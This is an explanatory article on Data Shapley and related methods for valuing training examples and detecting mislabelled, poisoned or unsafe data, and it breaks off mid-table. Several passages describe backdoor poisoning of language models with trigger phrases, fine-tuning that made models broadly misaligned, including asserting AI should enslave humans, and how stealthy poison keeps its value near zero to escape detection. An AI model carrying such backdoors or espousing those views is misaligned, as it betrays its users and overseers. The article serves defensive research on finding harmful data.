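# Data Shapley as a detector of poisoned and harmful training data

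## What is Data Shapley, and what counts as a harmful training example?

Data Shapley is a method for scoring each example in a machine-learning training set. The score, called a Data Shapley value, is the average change in a model's measured performance when the example is added to other training data. It is positive if the example tends to improve the model and negative if the example tends to make it worse.

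Data Shapley comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among players who had contributed unequally, and in 2019 two research groups applied it to data, both with the aim of working out how to pay people for it. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*) were building a market for medical records with a large American hospital and needed to split the analysts' payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019, *What is your data worth?*) named the method Data Shapley and also suggested using it to clean data, starting with the lowest-valued examples because they are the most likely to do damage. Researchers have since proposed using it to find labelling mistakes, examples planted by an attacker, and data that makes a language model less safe.

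### Examples as players

Ghorbani and Zou start from a fixed training set, a learning algorithm that turns any set of examples into a model, and a measure of the model's performance. The algorithm and the measure together define a utility function U, which assigns a number to every subset of the training set. That number is usually validation accuracy, the fraction of held-out examples that a model trained on the subset gets right. In regression it might be the negative mean squared error, and for a language model it might be based on perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. For the empty subset, *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) uses the performance of the best constant guess, which is an accuracy of 0.5 when there are two equally common classes.

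In game theory terms, the training examples are the players, a subset of them is a coalition, and the utility is the coalition's payoff. A player can also be a whole data source, such as a hospital.

An example has a value only relative to these ingredients. Ghorbani and Zou consider this reasonable because a patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, or help to predict one disease and not another. The dependence can also cause problems. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to the validation set but left the training data unchanged, and the training examples' values shrank towards zero. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which the values are easy to compute.

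### The formula

The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S is the change in utility when i joins S, or U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). One example can contribute a great deal to one subset and nothing to another, so a single number for it has to be some kind of average. For a training set D of n examples, the Data Shapley value of example i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr]$$

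For a given k, the inner sum adds up i's marginal contributions to all subsets of k − 1 other examples. Dividing by the binomial coefficient, which is the number of such subsets, gives the average contribution for that size. The outer sum then averages over the n possible sizes, from the empty set up to everything except i. Each size carries the same total weight, 1/n, however many subsets it has, so the weights on individual subsets are very uneven. With 100 training examples, the single subset of all 99 others counts for as much as the about 5 × 10²⁸ subsets of 49 others put together.

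Jia and colleagues give an equivalent description that makes these weights look less arbitrary. The examples arrive one by one in random order, and each is credited with the change in utility when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Since it is equally likely to arrive in any position, every subset size gets equal weight. Calculating the value exactly from the definition requires the utility of all 2ⁿ subsets, which for 30 examples means training more than a billion models. For most models, researchers can therefore only estimate the values.

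### Three examples, worked by hand

Take a task with two equally common classes and a training set of three examples. A and B have correct labels; C has a wrong one. Suppose that validation accuracy is 0.5 with no training data, 0.7 with A alone, 0.7 with B alone and 0.4 with C alone. A and B together give 0.9, C with either clean example gives 0.6, and all three together give 0.9. The marginal contributions are then:

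| Example | Joining the empty set | Joining one other (average) | Joining both others | Data Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.233 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.233 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.067 |

Each value is the unweighted average of the three numbers to its left. C lowers accuracy when it is the only example and when it joins a single clean one. When A and B are both present, they outweigh C, and accuracy stays at 0.9. C's value is still negative because the average includes the drops in accuracy from the smaller subsets.

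### The four axioms

There are many ways to average marginal contributions. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other rule satisfies four axioms at once. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, set them out for training data:

- Null player: an example that never changes the utility, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them have the same value, as A and B do above. Who supplied an example, or where it sits in the file, is irrelevant.
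- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of parts, an example's value is the sum of its values for the parts. Validation accuracy has one part for each validation example, so an analyst can trace a low value back to the particular validation examples behind it.
- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to what the whole training set achieves, U(D) − U(∅). In the three-example case they add up to 0.4, the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Papers often write U(D) alone, because they set the utility of the empty set to zero.

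Because of efficiency, if 10,000 examples together raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, their average value is 0.00004. This matters for detection because good examples in a large training set have values very close to zero, and a slight disadvantage or a slight error in the estimate can put an example below them.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the null player, symmetry and additivity conditions, and state that these fix the formula up to a constant. That claim is too strong, because other averages also meet these three conditions. Only Shapley's average meets the efficiency condition as well.

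### Semivalues and the leave-one-out score

Efficiency is also the axiom that someone hunting for bad data can most easily do without. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, point out that detection uses only the ranking: doubling every value breaks efficiency and moves no example up or down. Without that axiom there remains a whole family of rules, the semivalues. A semivalue is any weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the subset:

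$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w(k)\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=k-1}}\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr],\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}w(k)=n$$

The condition on the right makes the weights add up to one. Three choices of w(k) come up again and again in work on training data:

| Semivalue | w(k) | Total weight on subsets of 0, 1 and 2 others, when n = 3 | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
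| Shapley | 1 / C(n−1, k−1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.067 |
| Banzhaf | n / 2ⁿ⁻¹ for every k | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.075 |
| Leave-one-out | n when k = n, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Here C(n−1, k−1) is the same binomial coefficient as before.

The leave-one-out score is the simplest of them. It is the utility of the full training set minus its utility without the example, so it needs only one extra training run per example. But it puts all its weight on the largest subset, where A and B have already made up for C. C therefore scores exactly 0, the same as an example with no effect, even though it lowered accuracy in every smaller subset. C still ranks last here because A and B score 0.3 each. In a large training set, the ranking would no longer separate C from the clean examples, because most of them are individually dispensable and also score close to zero.

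Kwon and Zou observed this in real classification data. They took training sets of 200 examples, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples at each subset size. The two groups were clearly separated for small subsets, but the gap closed as the subsets grew, and beyond about 150 examples the confidence bands overlapped in all the datasets. Leave-one-out uses only the largest subset size. Data Shapley averages over all sizes, including the large ones where the two groups are hard to distinguish, and Kwon and Zou regard this as a flaw. Their own semivalue, Beta Shapley, has two adjustable parameters that can shift weight towards small subsets. One setting reproduces Data Shapley, and shifting weight towards large subsets approaches leave-one-out.

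The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, so most of the weight falls on medium-sized subsets, which are the most numerous. With 1,000 training examples, about 95% of it falls on subsets of roughly 470 to 530 other examples. Wang and Jia favour the Banzhaf value because noise in the utility disturbs its ranking least. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) also found that replacing one reasonable utility with another changed the Banzhaf ranking less than it changed the rankings from Shapley or a version of Beta Shapley on almost every dataset.

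So whether a training example has a low value depends on the utility and the weighting, as *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out for semivalues in general. The weighting can obscure a harm that the utility measures, and no weighting can reveal a harm that the utility leaves out.

### What a harmful example damages

"Harmful example" is a general term for training data that someone would want to find and remove, and it covers several kinds of data that otherwise have little in common.

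Ordinary harmful examples are mislabelled or corrupted, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "fish" or an image full of random noise. They damage general accuracy, which is what the usual utility function measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that if swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the subset, then no bad example can have a higher Data Shapley value than a clean one. They argue that this condition generally holds for mislabelled or very noisy data and any reasonable learning algorithm. It holds for A, B and C. In experiments with deliberately flipped labels, Data Shapley broadly ranks examples as expected, though it does better on some datasets than others.

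A poisoned example is one that somebody has deliberately inserted or altered to change what the model does. Some poison is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In one case it describes, spam emails filled with words from legitimate mail led a spam filter to block real messages. An attacker may also just flip labels, and the poisoned examples can then look the same as honest mistakes. Availability attacks may need a large share of the training data, and they usually show up in standard performance metrics. One early defence excluded an example from training if adding it lowered accuracy, which is a test of a single marginal contribution. Data Shapley extends this test to many subsets of the training data, so availability poisoning is a natural target for it.

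A harder case is the backdoor, a behaviour that poisoned examples teach the model to show only when a trigger appears in the input. In the first such attack on image classifiers, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch in the picture. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attacker in their scenario wants to keep normal behaviour intact, so they note that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers on a few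 chosen inputs.

If no validation input contains the trigger, and a poisoned example leaves the model's behaviour on all other inputs unchanged, then the example never changes the utility. It is therefore a null player, and the axioms give it a value of zero. A real backdoor example will rarely meet these conditions exactly, since it may also degrade a model trained on a very small subset. But an attacker who succeeds in staying hidden in effect pushes the example's value towards zero, where the values of good examples also lie.

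Unsafe examples make a language model more likely to give dangerous or misaligned answers, and their text need not look dangerous. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, in some cases asserting that AI should enslave humans. A careful reviewer could have spotted the flaws in that code, but harmful data can also have no visible flaws. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those sequences picked up the misalignment.

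Ordinary instruction data can also harm a model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning on widely used, benign datasets weakens a model's safeguards, and that a small part of the data causes most of the damage. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were over-represented in that part, and filters that judge an example by its content have difficulty detecting it. Which examples cause the most misalignment depends on the model, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

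If the utility is a maths score, a maths question that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests can still deserve a high value, because it may well improve the model's maths. Adding a safety score to the utility only partly helps. By linearity, the example's value is then the sum of its values for maths and safety, so a gain of 0.002 in maths would hide a loss of 0.001 in safety. Detecting the loss requires measuring safety separately, which means knowing in advance what kind of bad behaviour to test for.

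The definition gives good reason to hope that a low value can reveal mislabelled data and poison aimed at general accuracy, provided that the estimates are accurate enough to rank examples. Whether a low value can reveal backdoors and unsafe data depends first on whether the utility function includes the behaviour that those examples change.

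## How are Data Shapley values computed, and what does that cost?

An exact Data Shapley value requires the utility of all 2ⁿ subsets of the training data, and so up to 2ⁿ trainings. Each marginal contribution of an example i is the difference in utility between a subset with i and the same subset without it. Every subset is needed because it appears in one of these differences, and each difference has a positive weight in the formula.

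Each additional example doubles the number of utilities needed to compute exact values, so 1,000 examples require about 10³⁰¹. To check their estimates against exact values, Ghorbani and Zou used synthetic training sets of 4 to 14 examples, the largest of which has 16,384 subsets. For larger sets, researchers either estimate the values from a sample of subsets or switch to a model whose values can be computed with a shortcut formula.

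### Permutation sampling

Most estimates start from the description of the value as an average over random orders of arrival. In symbols,

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where π is a random order of the training set and P is the set of examples that come before i in it. The three-example case from earlier has six orders. The mislabelled example C comes first in two of them and lowers accuracy from 0.5 to 0.4. It comes second in two and lowers accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6. In the last two it comes third and leaves accuracy at 0.9. The average of the six changes is −0.067, the same as before.

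Permutation sampling estimates this average from a random selection of orders instead of all n!. The estimate is unbiased, so it is neither too high nor too low on average. Within each order, the credits of all the examples add up to U(D) − U(∅), because each example's credit is measured from the utility reached after adding the previous one. The estimates therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom even after a single order, when the individual values are still very rough.

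### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou turned permutation sampling into a practical algorithm, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley), which works as follows:

1. Train a model on the full training set and measure its utility, U(D).
2. Draw a random order of the examples.
3. Train a model on the first example alone. The change in utility from the empty set is that example's credit.
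4. Add the next example, retrain on everything added so far, and record the change in utility as the new example's credit. Repeat for the examples that follow.
5. Once the utility is within a set tolerance of U(D), stop training and give all remaining examples in this order a credit of zero.
6. Draw another order and start again, until each example's average credit stops changing much.

The fifth step, truncation, is justified because utility is a noisy measurement. A model's accuracy would differ slightly on another validation set of the same size. Ghorbani and Zou estimate this noise by resampling the validation set and base the tolerance on that estimate, because they see little point in computing differences smaller than the noise.

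Without truncation, 1,000 orders of 1,000 examples require about a million training runs. If each run takes one second, the work takes about 12 days on a single machine. If each takes a minute, it takes almost two years, although several machines can work on different orders at once.

Truncation can greatly reduce the computing time. When Ghorbani and Zou stopped every order at a fixed position, the values from the first 25% of each order had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated values. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.) With 1,000 examples, stopping there leaves 250,000 trainings, each on 250 or fewer examples. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, these trainings take only about 6% of the original computing time.

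The direct evidence that TMC-Shapley is accurate comes from the sets of 4 to 14 examples, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. These results support the algorithm but give little indication of how many orders a training set of several thousand examples needs. Computing time is the tighter limit. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, found that TMC-Shapley could handle up to about 1,000 examples with simple models such as logistic regression and shallow neural networks. With more data or deep networks, it did not finish in a reasonable time.

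Researchers can reduce the computation by making each training run faster or by doing fewer runs. For image tasks, Ghorbani and Zou retrained only the top layer of large pretrained networks. They also valued groups of examples, such as 146 demographic groups in a set of 60,000 hospital patients, instead of single examples. A low group value can point to a bad source of data, but it does not identify which records in the group are bad.

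### What truncation leaves out

Truncation replaces marginal contributions to large subsets with zeros. This probably does little to hide mislabelled examples, since Kwon and Zou found that their marginal contributions differ from those of clean examples mainly in small subsets. But truncation can miss harm that appears only in large training sets.

Suppose that a training set of 1,000 examples contains 40 poisoned ones, and that the attack has no effect until 30 of them are present. If every order stops after 250 examples, it will include 10 poisoned examples on average and practically never 30. The estimated values would then reflect none of the harm, even if the utility function measured exactly the behaviour that the attacker wanted. Complete orders would always reach the threshold of 30, and the estimated values would divide the harm among the poisoned examples.

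The stopping rule can also fail because U(D) already includes the damage from the poison. Suppose the clean examples alone would give an accuracy of 0.90 and the poison lowers it to 0.85. An order that begins with mostly clean examples may reach 0.85 while accuracy is still rising. The algorithm then stops because the utility is within the tolerance of U(D), and the remaining poisoned examples get zeros instead of negative credits. Someone looking for this kind of poison should run at least some of the orders to the end, despite the extra computation.

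### Gradient Shapley

Many models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on some of the training examples. For these models, Ghorbani and Zou offer Gradient Shapley, a method that takes less computation. It starts from a model with random parameters, takes one gradient step on the first example in the order, measures the utility, and then does the same for each example that follows. Each example's credit is the change in utility from its own step.

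Each order now takes one pass through the data instead of up to 1,000 separate trainings. Using 1,000 orders therefore takes 1,000 passes, but it still requires a million validation measurements. Models normally train for many passes, so Ghorbani and Zou look for the step size that gives the best model after one. This step size is usually larger than normal.

Gradient Shapley saves computation, but it values examples for a different, half-trained model. The order of the examples also changes the model, so the utility no longer depends only on the subset. How much this matters depends on the task. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples, Gradient Shapley's correlation with TMC-Shapley was 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.80 to 0.88 for a neural network. On two image datasets with deliberately flipped labels, it was only 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, Gradient Shapley found the flipped labels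 about as well as TMC-Shapley and better than the leave-one-out score. Two sets of values can apparently differ a good deal and still rank most of the same bad examples near the bottom.

### Group testing

Each training run in permutation sampling provides little information, because the utility of a subset contributes to the credit of at most two examples, the one just added and the one added next. Jia and colleagues wanted to use every training run to help value all the examples, so they borrowed an idea from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes many samples and tests the mixture.

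Their method draws random subsets, with very small and very large ones the most likely, and trains one model on each. It then estimates the difference between the values of each pair of examples i and j:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j \approx \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(S_t)\,(\beta_{ti}-\beta_{tj}),\qquad Z=2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

T is the number of subsets, and β is 1 if the example is in subset t and 0 otherwise. The sum adds the utility of each subset that contains i but not j, and subtracts the utility of each subset that contains j but not i. The last step is to find values that fit all the differences and add up to U(D).

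In theory, group testing needs far fewer trainings than permutation sampling to reach a given accuracy. The number grows as n(log n)² for group testing and as n² log n for permutation sampling. With n = 1,000 examples, group testing needs about 145 times fewer trainings, ignoring constant factors.

*A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) used a tighter analysis to cut the number of trainings the method needs to guarantee a given accuracy by a factor of about eight. It halved the number again by adding an imaginary example that never changes the utility. This example's value is known to be zero, so each real example needs to be compared only with it. The paper also explains why the method disappoints. A subset that contains both examples in a pair, or neither, adds nothing to the estimate of the difference between their values. By the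 paper's formula, with 1,000 examples only about 13% of the subsets help with any given pair.

Several studies found no observable advantage for group testing over permutation sampling. Permutation sampling measures an example's effect directly, as the difference in utility between two models whose training sets differ only by that example. Group testing adds and subtracts the utilities, say 0.91 and 0.88, of subsets that have little in common. Most of the variation between these utilities is unrelated to i or j, the two examples being compared, and averaging it out takes a great many subsets.

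### Regression-adjusted estimators

The most accurate general estimators of 2025 and 2026 keep the reuse and get rid of most of that variation. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this by first learning to predict the utility. They measure the utilities of a random sample of subsets and fit a simple model f that predicts a subset's utility from the list of its members. The simple model is either linear or a collection of decision trees, because there are fast algorithms for the exact Shapley values of both. They then correct for whatever f got wrong:

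$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \text{a sampled estimate of } \phi_i(U-f)$$

By the linearity axiom, the Shapley values of f and of the prediction errors U − f add up to the Shapley values of U. If f predicts well, the errors are small, and so is the sampling noise in estimating their Shapley values. In the main version, Witter and colleagues fit f on 90% of the subsets and calculate the correction on the other 10%, then rotate the split until every subset has been used for a correction. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if f fits poorly. They call the method Regression MSR, where MSR stands for maximum sample reuse.

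*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values from only part of the utility function. Any utility function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement (all the other examples), and an odd part, which has the opposite sign for the two. The even part has no effect on the Shapley value, because whatever an example adds to it by joining one subset, the example subtracts by joining another subset with the same weight. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, samples subsets together with their complements and fits only the odd part, using decision trees to choose which combinations of examples to include.

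The table compares the main estimators. The errors come from Witter and colleagues and are averages over eight datasets. The ranks, where 1 is the best possible, come from Fumagalli and colleagues, who compared 11 estimators on eight problems. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP are older methods that fit a linear regression to the sampled utilities.

| Estimator | Relative squared error, 40 utilities per player | Average rank, about 100 utilities per player |
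|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 5.62 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | – |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 3.25 |
| Regression MSR with trees | 0.00014 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | – | 1.50 |

Regression MSR's squared error is about one-eleventh that of permutation sampling, so its estimates are typically off by about 1% instead of 4%. On the largest problem Fumagalli and colleagues tried, with 101 players, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for Regression MSR and 2.7 for permutation sampling.

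These rankings vary by problem. Regression MSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on the two problems that involved neural networks, but worse than plain permutation sampling on a 30-player cancer dataset. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a way to calculate exact values for neural networks on problems that were previously too large for exact calculation. Measured against those values, Leverage SHAP beat Kernel SHAP, as expected, but the tree version of Regression MSR did well on some datasets and poorly on others. Its accuracy depends on how well a set of decision trees can approximate the utility function.

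A bigger caveat for finding bad training data is that the players in all these tests were the input features of a prediction, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and there were at most about 100 of them. Computing another utility meant running a finished model again, not training a new one. With 1,000 training examples, 40 utilities per player would mean 40,000 trainings, enough for permutation sampling to complete only 40 orders. The simple model would have to learn the separate effects of 1,000 examples on accuracy, most of them tiny. Regression adjustment may well still help, but not necessarily by a factor of 11. And with very few utilities per player, which is all that many people could compute if each one required a training run, Regression MSR with trees does worse than Kernel SHAP.

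### KNN-Shapley

Exact Shapley values take little compute for one common type of model, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier. It classifies an input using the labels of the K most similar training examples, and needs no training beyond storing the data. Jia et al. (2019) found a recursion that computes the exact Shapley values of all the training examples for this model. The method is now usually called KNN-Shapley. Wang and Jia (2023) restate it and propose a correction in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*.

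Start with a single validation example. The utility of a subset is the number of correct labels among its K nearest members, divided by K. Sort the training examples from the nearest (number 1) to the farthest (number n), and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the same label as the validation example and 0 if it has a different one. Then work inwards from the farthest example:

$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{\max(K,n)},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

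The second formula compares two adjacent examples in the sorted list. If both labels are correct or both are incorrect, the examples are interchangeable, so they have the same value. Otherwise, swapping one for the other changes the utility by 1/K, but only if the subset contains fewer than K closer examples. There are i − 1 closer examples, and under the Shapley weighting the number of them in the subset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. The chance that it is below K is therefore min(K, i)/i.

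Here is the calculation for five training examples and K = 1, so that the classifier simply copies the label of the nearest example:

| Example | Label | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | wrong | 0 / 5 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 0 + 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | right | 0.25 + 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.25 − 1/2 | −0.25 |
| 1 (nearest) | right | −0.25 + 1 | 0.75 |

The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. With all five examples present, the classifier copies example 1's label and never uses example 2, so example 2's leave-one-out score is 0. Its Shapley value is negative because in some subsets without example 1, the classifier uses example 2 instead of a correctly labeled example.

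Example 5 also has a wrong label, but its value is 0 because the utility function gives the empty set a utility of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Wang and Jia's correction gives the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. It also divides by the number of neighbours present when there are fewer than K. In this example, with two classes, all five values fall by 0.1 and the ranking stays the same. With K = 5 the ranking can change, but not by much. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the examples. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of bad examples caught with the share of flags that were right. The correction raised the score on seven of the datasets, by at most 0.015.

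Because of linearity, the values for a whole validation set can be computed separately for each validation example and then added up. Most of the time goes to sorting the training examples by distance for each one, which takes on the order of n log n steps. Researchers have also extended the shortcut to other models. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) covers classifiers that give some neighbours more weight than others. With two classes, the time needed to compute exact values after sorting now grows in proportion to n instead of n². *Local Shapley* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the fact that in some models only a few training examples can affect a given prediction, such as those in the same leaf of a decision tree. Subsets that differ only in the other examples have the same utility, so the model needs to be trained only once for all of them.

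For a training set of 1,000 examples, the methods compare as follows. They differ in accuracy, and whoever runs them chooses the number of orders or utilities.

| Method | Trainings |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Permutation sampling, 1,000 orders | about 1,000,000 |
| TMC-Shapley, 1,000 orders stopped at 25% | 250,000, all on small subsets |
| Regression MSR, 40 utilities per example | 40,000 |
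| Leave-one-out | 1,001 |
| Gradient Shapley, 1,000 orders | 1,000 single passes |
| KNN-Shapley | none |

### Using nearest neighbours as a stand-in

Wu and colleagues suggest using KNN-Shapley values as estimates for the model of interest, even when that model is not a nearest-neighbour classifier, as is usually the case. They first pass each image through a trained network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for neighbours among the embeddings. On a standard image dataset, this was several orders of magnitude faster than the methods that retrain the model. It also did at least as well on most of their tasks, including finding wrong labels, but TMC-Shapley and Gradient Shapley were slightly better at choosing which census records to keep for training a small neural network.

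The values themselves can differ considerably between models, though. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers, using three types of model. The rank correlation between the values for logistic regression and nearest neighbours averaged only 0.32 and was negative for one cancer. Some of this disagreement comes from changing the model at all, since logistic regression and random forests, the third model, also agreed only moderately, at 0.52, but the nearest-neighbour values differed most from the others.

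For poisoned and unsafe data, the more serious problem is that the stand-in does not learn. A training example can only affect validation examples that are close to it in an embedding fixed in advance. The embedding has to come from other data, because otherwise the training examples would also influence the embedding, and the formula would miss that effect. A neural network, by contrast, can learn a general rule from a few examples and apply it to inputs that look nothing like them. If the embedding network ignores a small trigger patch, a poisoned image will be placed among ordinary images of the same object, and its KNN-Shapley value will depend on whether its label matches theirs. This works when the attacker has changed the label, but when the label is correct and the harm comes from what the real model learns from the patch, the value does not reflect that harm.

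The same goes for text that makes one language model misbehave and not another. Detecting such text requires values computed for the actual model, but most people can't retrain a large language model even a few dozen times. In-Run Data Shapley addresses this by valuing examples during a single training run.

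## How well do low values find mislabelled and corrupted examples?

Most tests of this question begin with data whose labels are largely correct. Researchers change some of the labels at random, compute the values, and check how many of the changed examples rank near the bottom. Ghorbani and Zou ran three such tests in 2019:

| Training data | Model | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 emails, spam or not | naive Bayes, which works from word counts | 600 |
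| 1,000 photographs of five kinds of flower | logistic regression on features from a pretrained network | 100 |
| 1,000 pictures of clothing, T-shirts and tops or shirts | small convolutional neural network | 100 |

They measured utility on a separate set of 1,000 examples. Then they went through the training data from the lowest value up, as a person checking labels would, and counted the flipped labels. On all three datasets, the flipped labels turned up early, after fewer checks than with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but on the emails and the clothing it was about as useful as checking in random order.

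In another test they damaged the images instead of the labels. They took 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of fish, added random noise to the pixels of 100 of the 1,000 images, and trained a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. As they added more noise, the average value of the noisy images fell relative to that of the clean ones. They averaged the results at each noise level over ten random choices of the 100 images. This is weaker evidence than the label tests give, because many noisy images could still rank above clean ones even when their average value is lower.

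In a less artificial experiment, Ghorbani and Zou used 1,155 pictures of skin lesions that they had collected with an image search engine, some of which were presumably mislabelled or irrelevant. They valued each picture by how much it helped in training a model to classify expert photographs. Dropping the pictures with negative values and weighting the rest in proportion to their values raised accuracy on other expert photographs from 29.6% to 37.8%. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from finding errors, because some may have come from the weighting or from dropping correctly labelled pictures that looked unlike the expert ones.

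### Beta Shapley and the case for small subsets

Clean and mislabelled examples differ most in what they add to small subsets, and Kwon and Zou (2022) give a statistical reason for this. One more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty of data. If the utility is the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, doubling the subset size cuts the typical change to about a quarter. The random variation in an example's average contribution does not shrink as fast, so the ratio of signal to noise falls. Simulations with 500 training examples generally showed this decline.

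Beta Shapley therefore gives small subsets more weight. In the semivalue formula from earlier, its weights are

$$w(k)=n\,\frac{B(k+\beta-1,\;n-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics, and α and β are the two adjustable parameters. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Choose a fraction t at random, and then include each of the other examples in the subset with probability t. With Data Shapley, which is Beta(1,1), every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With Beta(16,1), t is below a quarter 99% of the time.

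Kwon and Zou compared several settings on 15 classification datasets, using logistic regression and flipping 10% of the labels. They divided each method's values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value was below the lower cluster centre. The table gives each method's average F1 score and the average size of the subsets it uses.

| Method | Average subset size, as a share of the other examples | Average F1 |
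|---|---|---|
| First contribution only | a single example | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 6% | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 20% | 0.451 |
| Data Shapley | 50% | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | 80% | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 94% | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 |

Flagging every example would have scored 0.182, so leave-one-out was useless here. Putting more weight on small subsets helps up to a point. A model trained on only two examples often fails altogether, which is probably why the method in the first row does slightly worse than Beta(16,1).

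The advantage of Beta(16,1) over Data Shapley varied a lot between datasets. On a dataset of fraudulent transactions, Beta(16,1) had an F1 score of 0.591 and Data Shapley had 0.427, while on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, both scored 0.272. Even the best average F1 score, 0.46, is modest. A detector would get that score if it caught 46% of the wrong labels and 46% of its flags were correct.

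When Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples and retrained the model, Data Shapley's choices raised accuracy most, slightly more than Beta Shapley's. They attribute this to removal starting from the full training set, which makes contributions to large subsets matter more. The best weighting for finding wrong labels is therefore not necessarily the best for deciding what to delete.

### Data Shapley in the benchmarks

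In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven data valuation methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, flipping between 5% and 20% of the labels. Most of the methods used logistic regression as the model.

Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding flipped labels. It trains many models, each on a random sample of the training set, and checks how often the models that did not see an example predict its given label. On one physics dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random values scored 0.29. Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and KNN-Shapley formed a middle group. Leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf, among others, did about as well as random values.

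The ranking changed when Jiang and colleagues added noise to the inputs instead of flipping labels. A method called LAVA generally did best. It measures how far the training data are from a clean validation set and how much each example adds to that distance. The Shapley methods still beat random values, but Data Shapley and Beta Shapley had middling results and took far longer to compute than the other methods.

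A later rerun was much less favourable to Data Shapley. Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024), in *LossVal*, used the same six main datasets and the same noise levels, but with small neural networks in place of logistic regression. Their own method, LossVal, learns a weight for each example while the model trains. These are the average F1 scores:

| Method | Flipped labels | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
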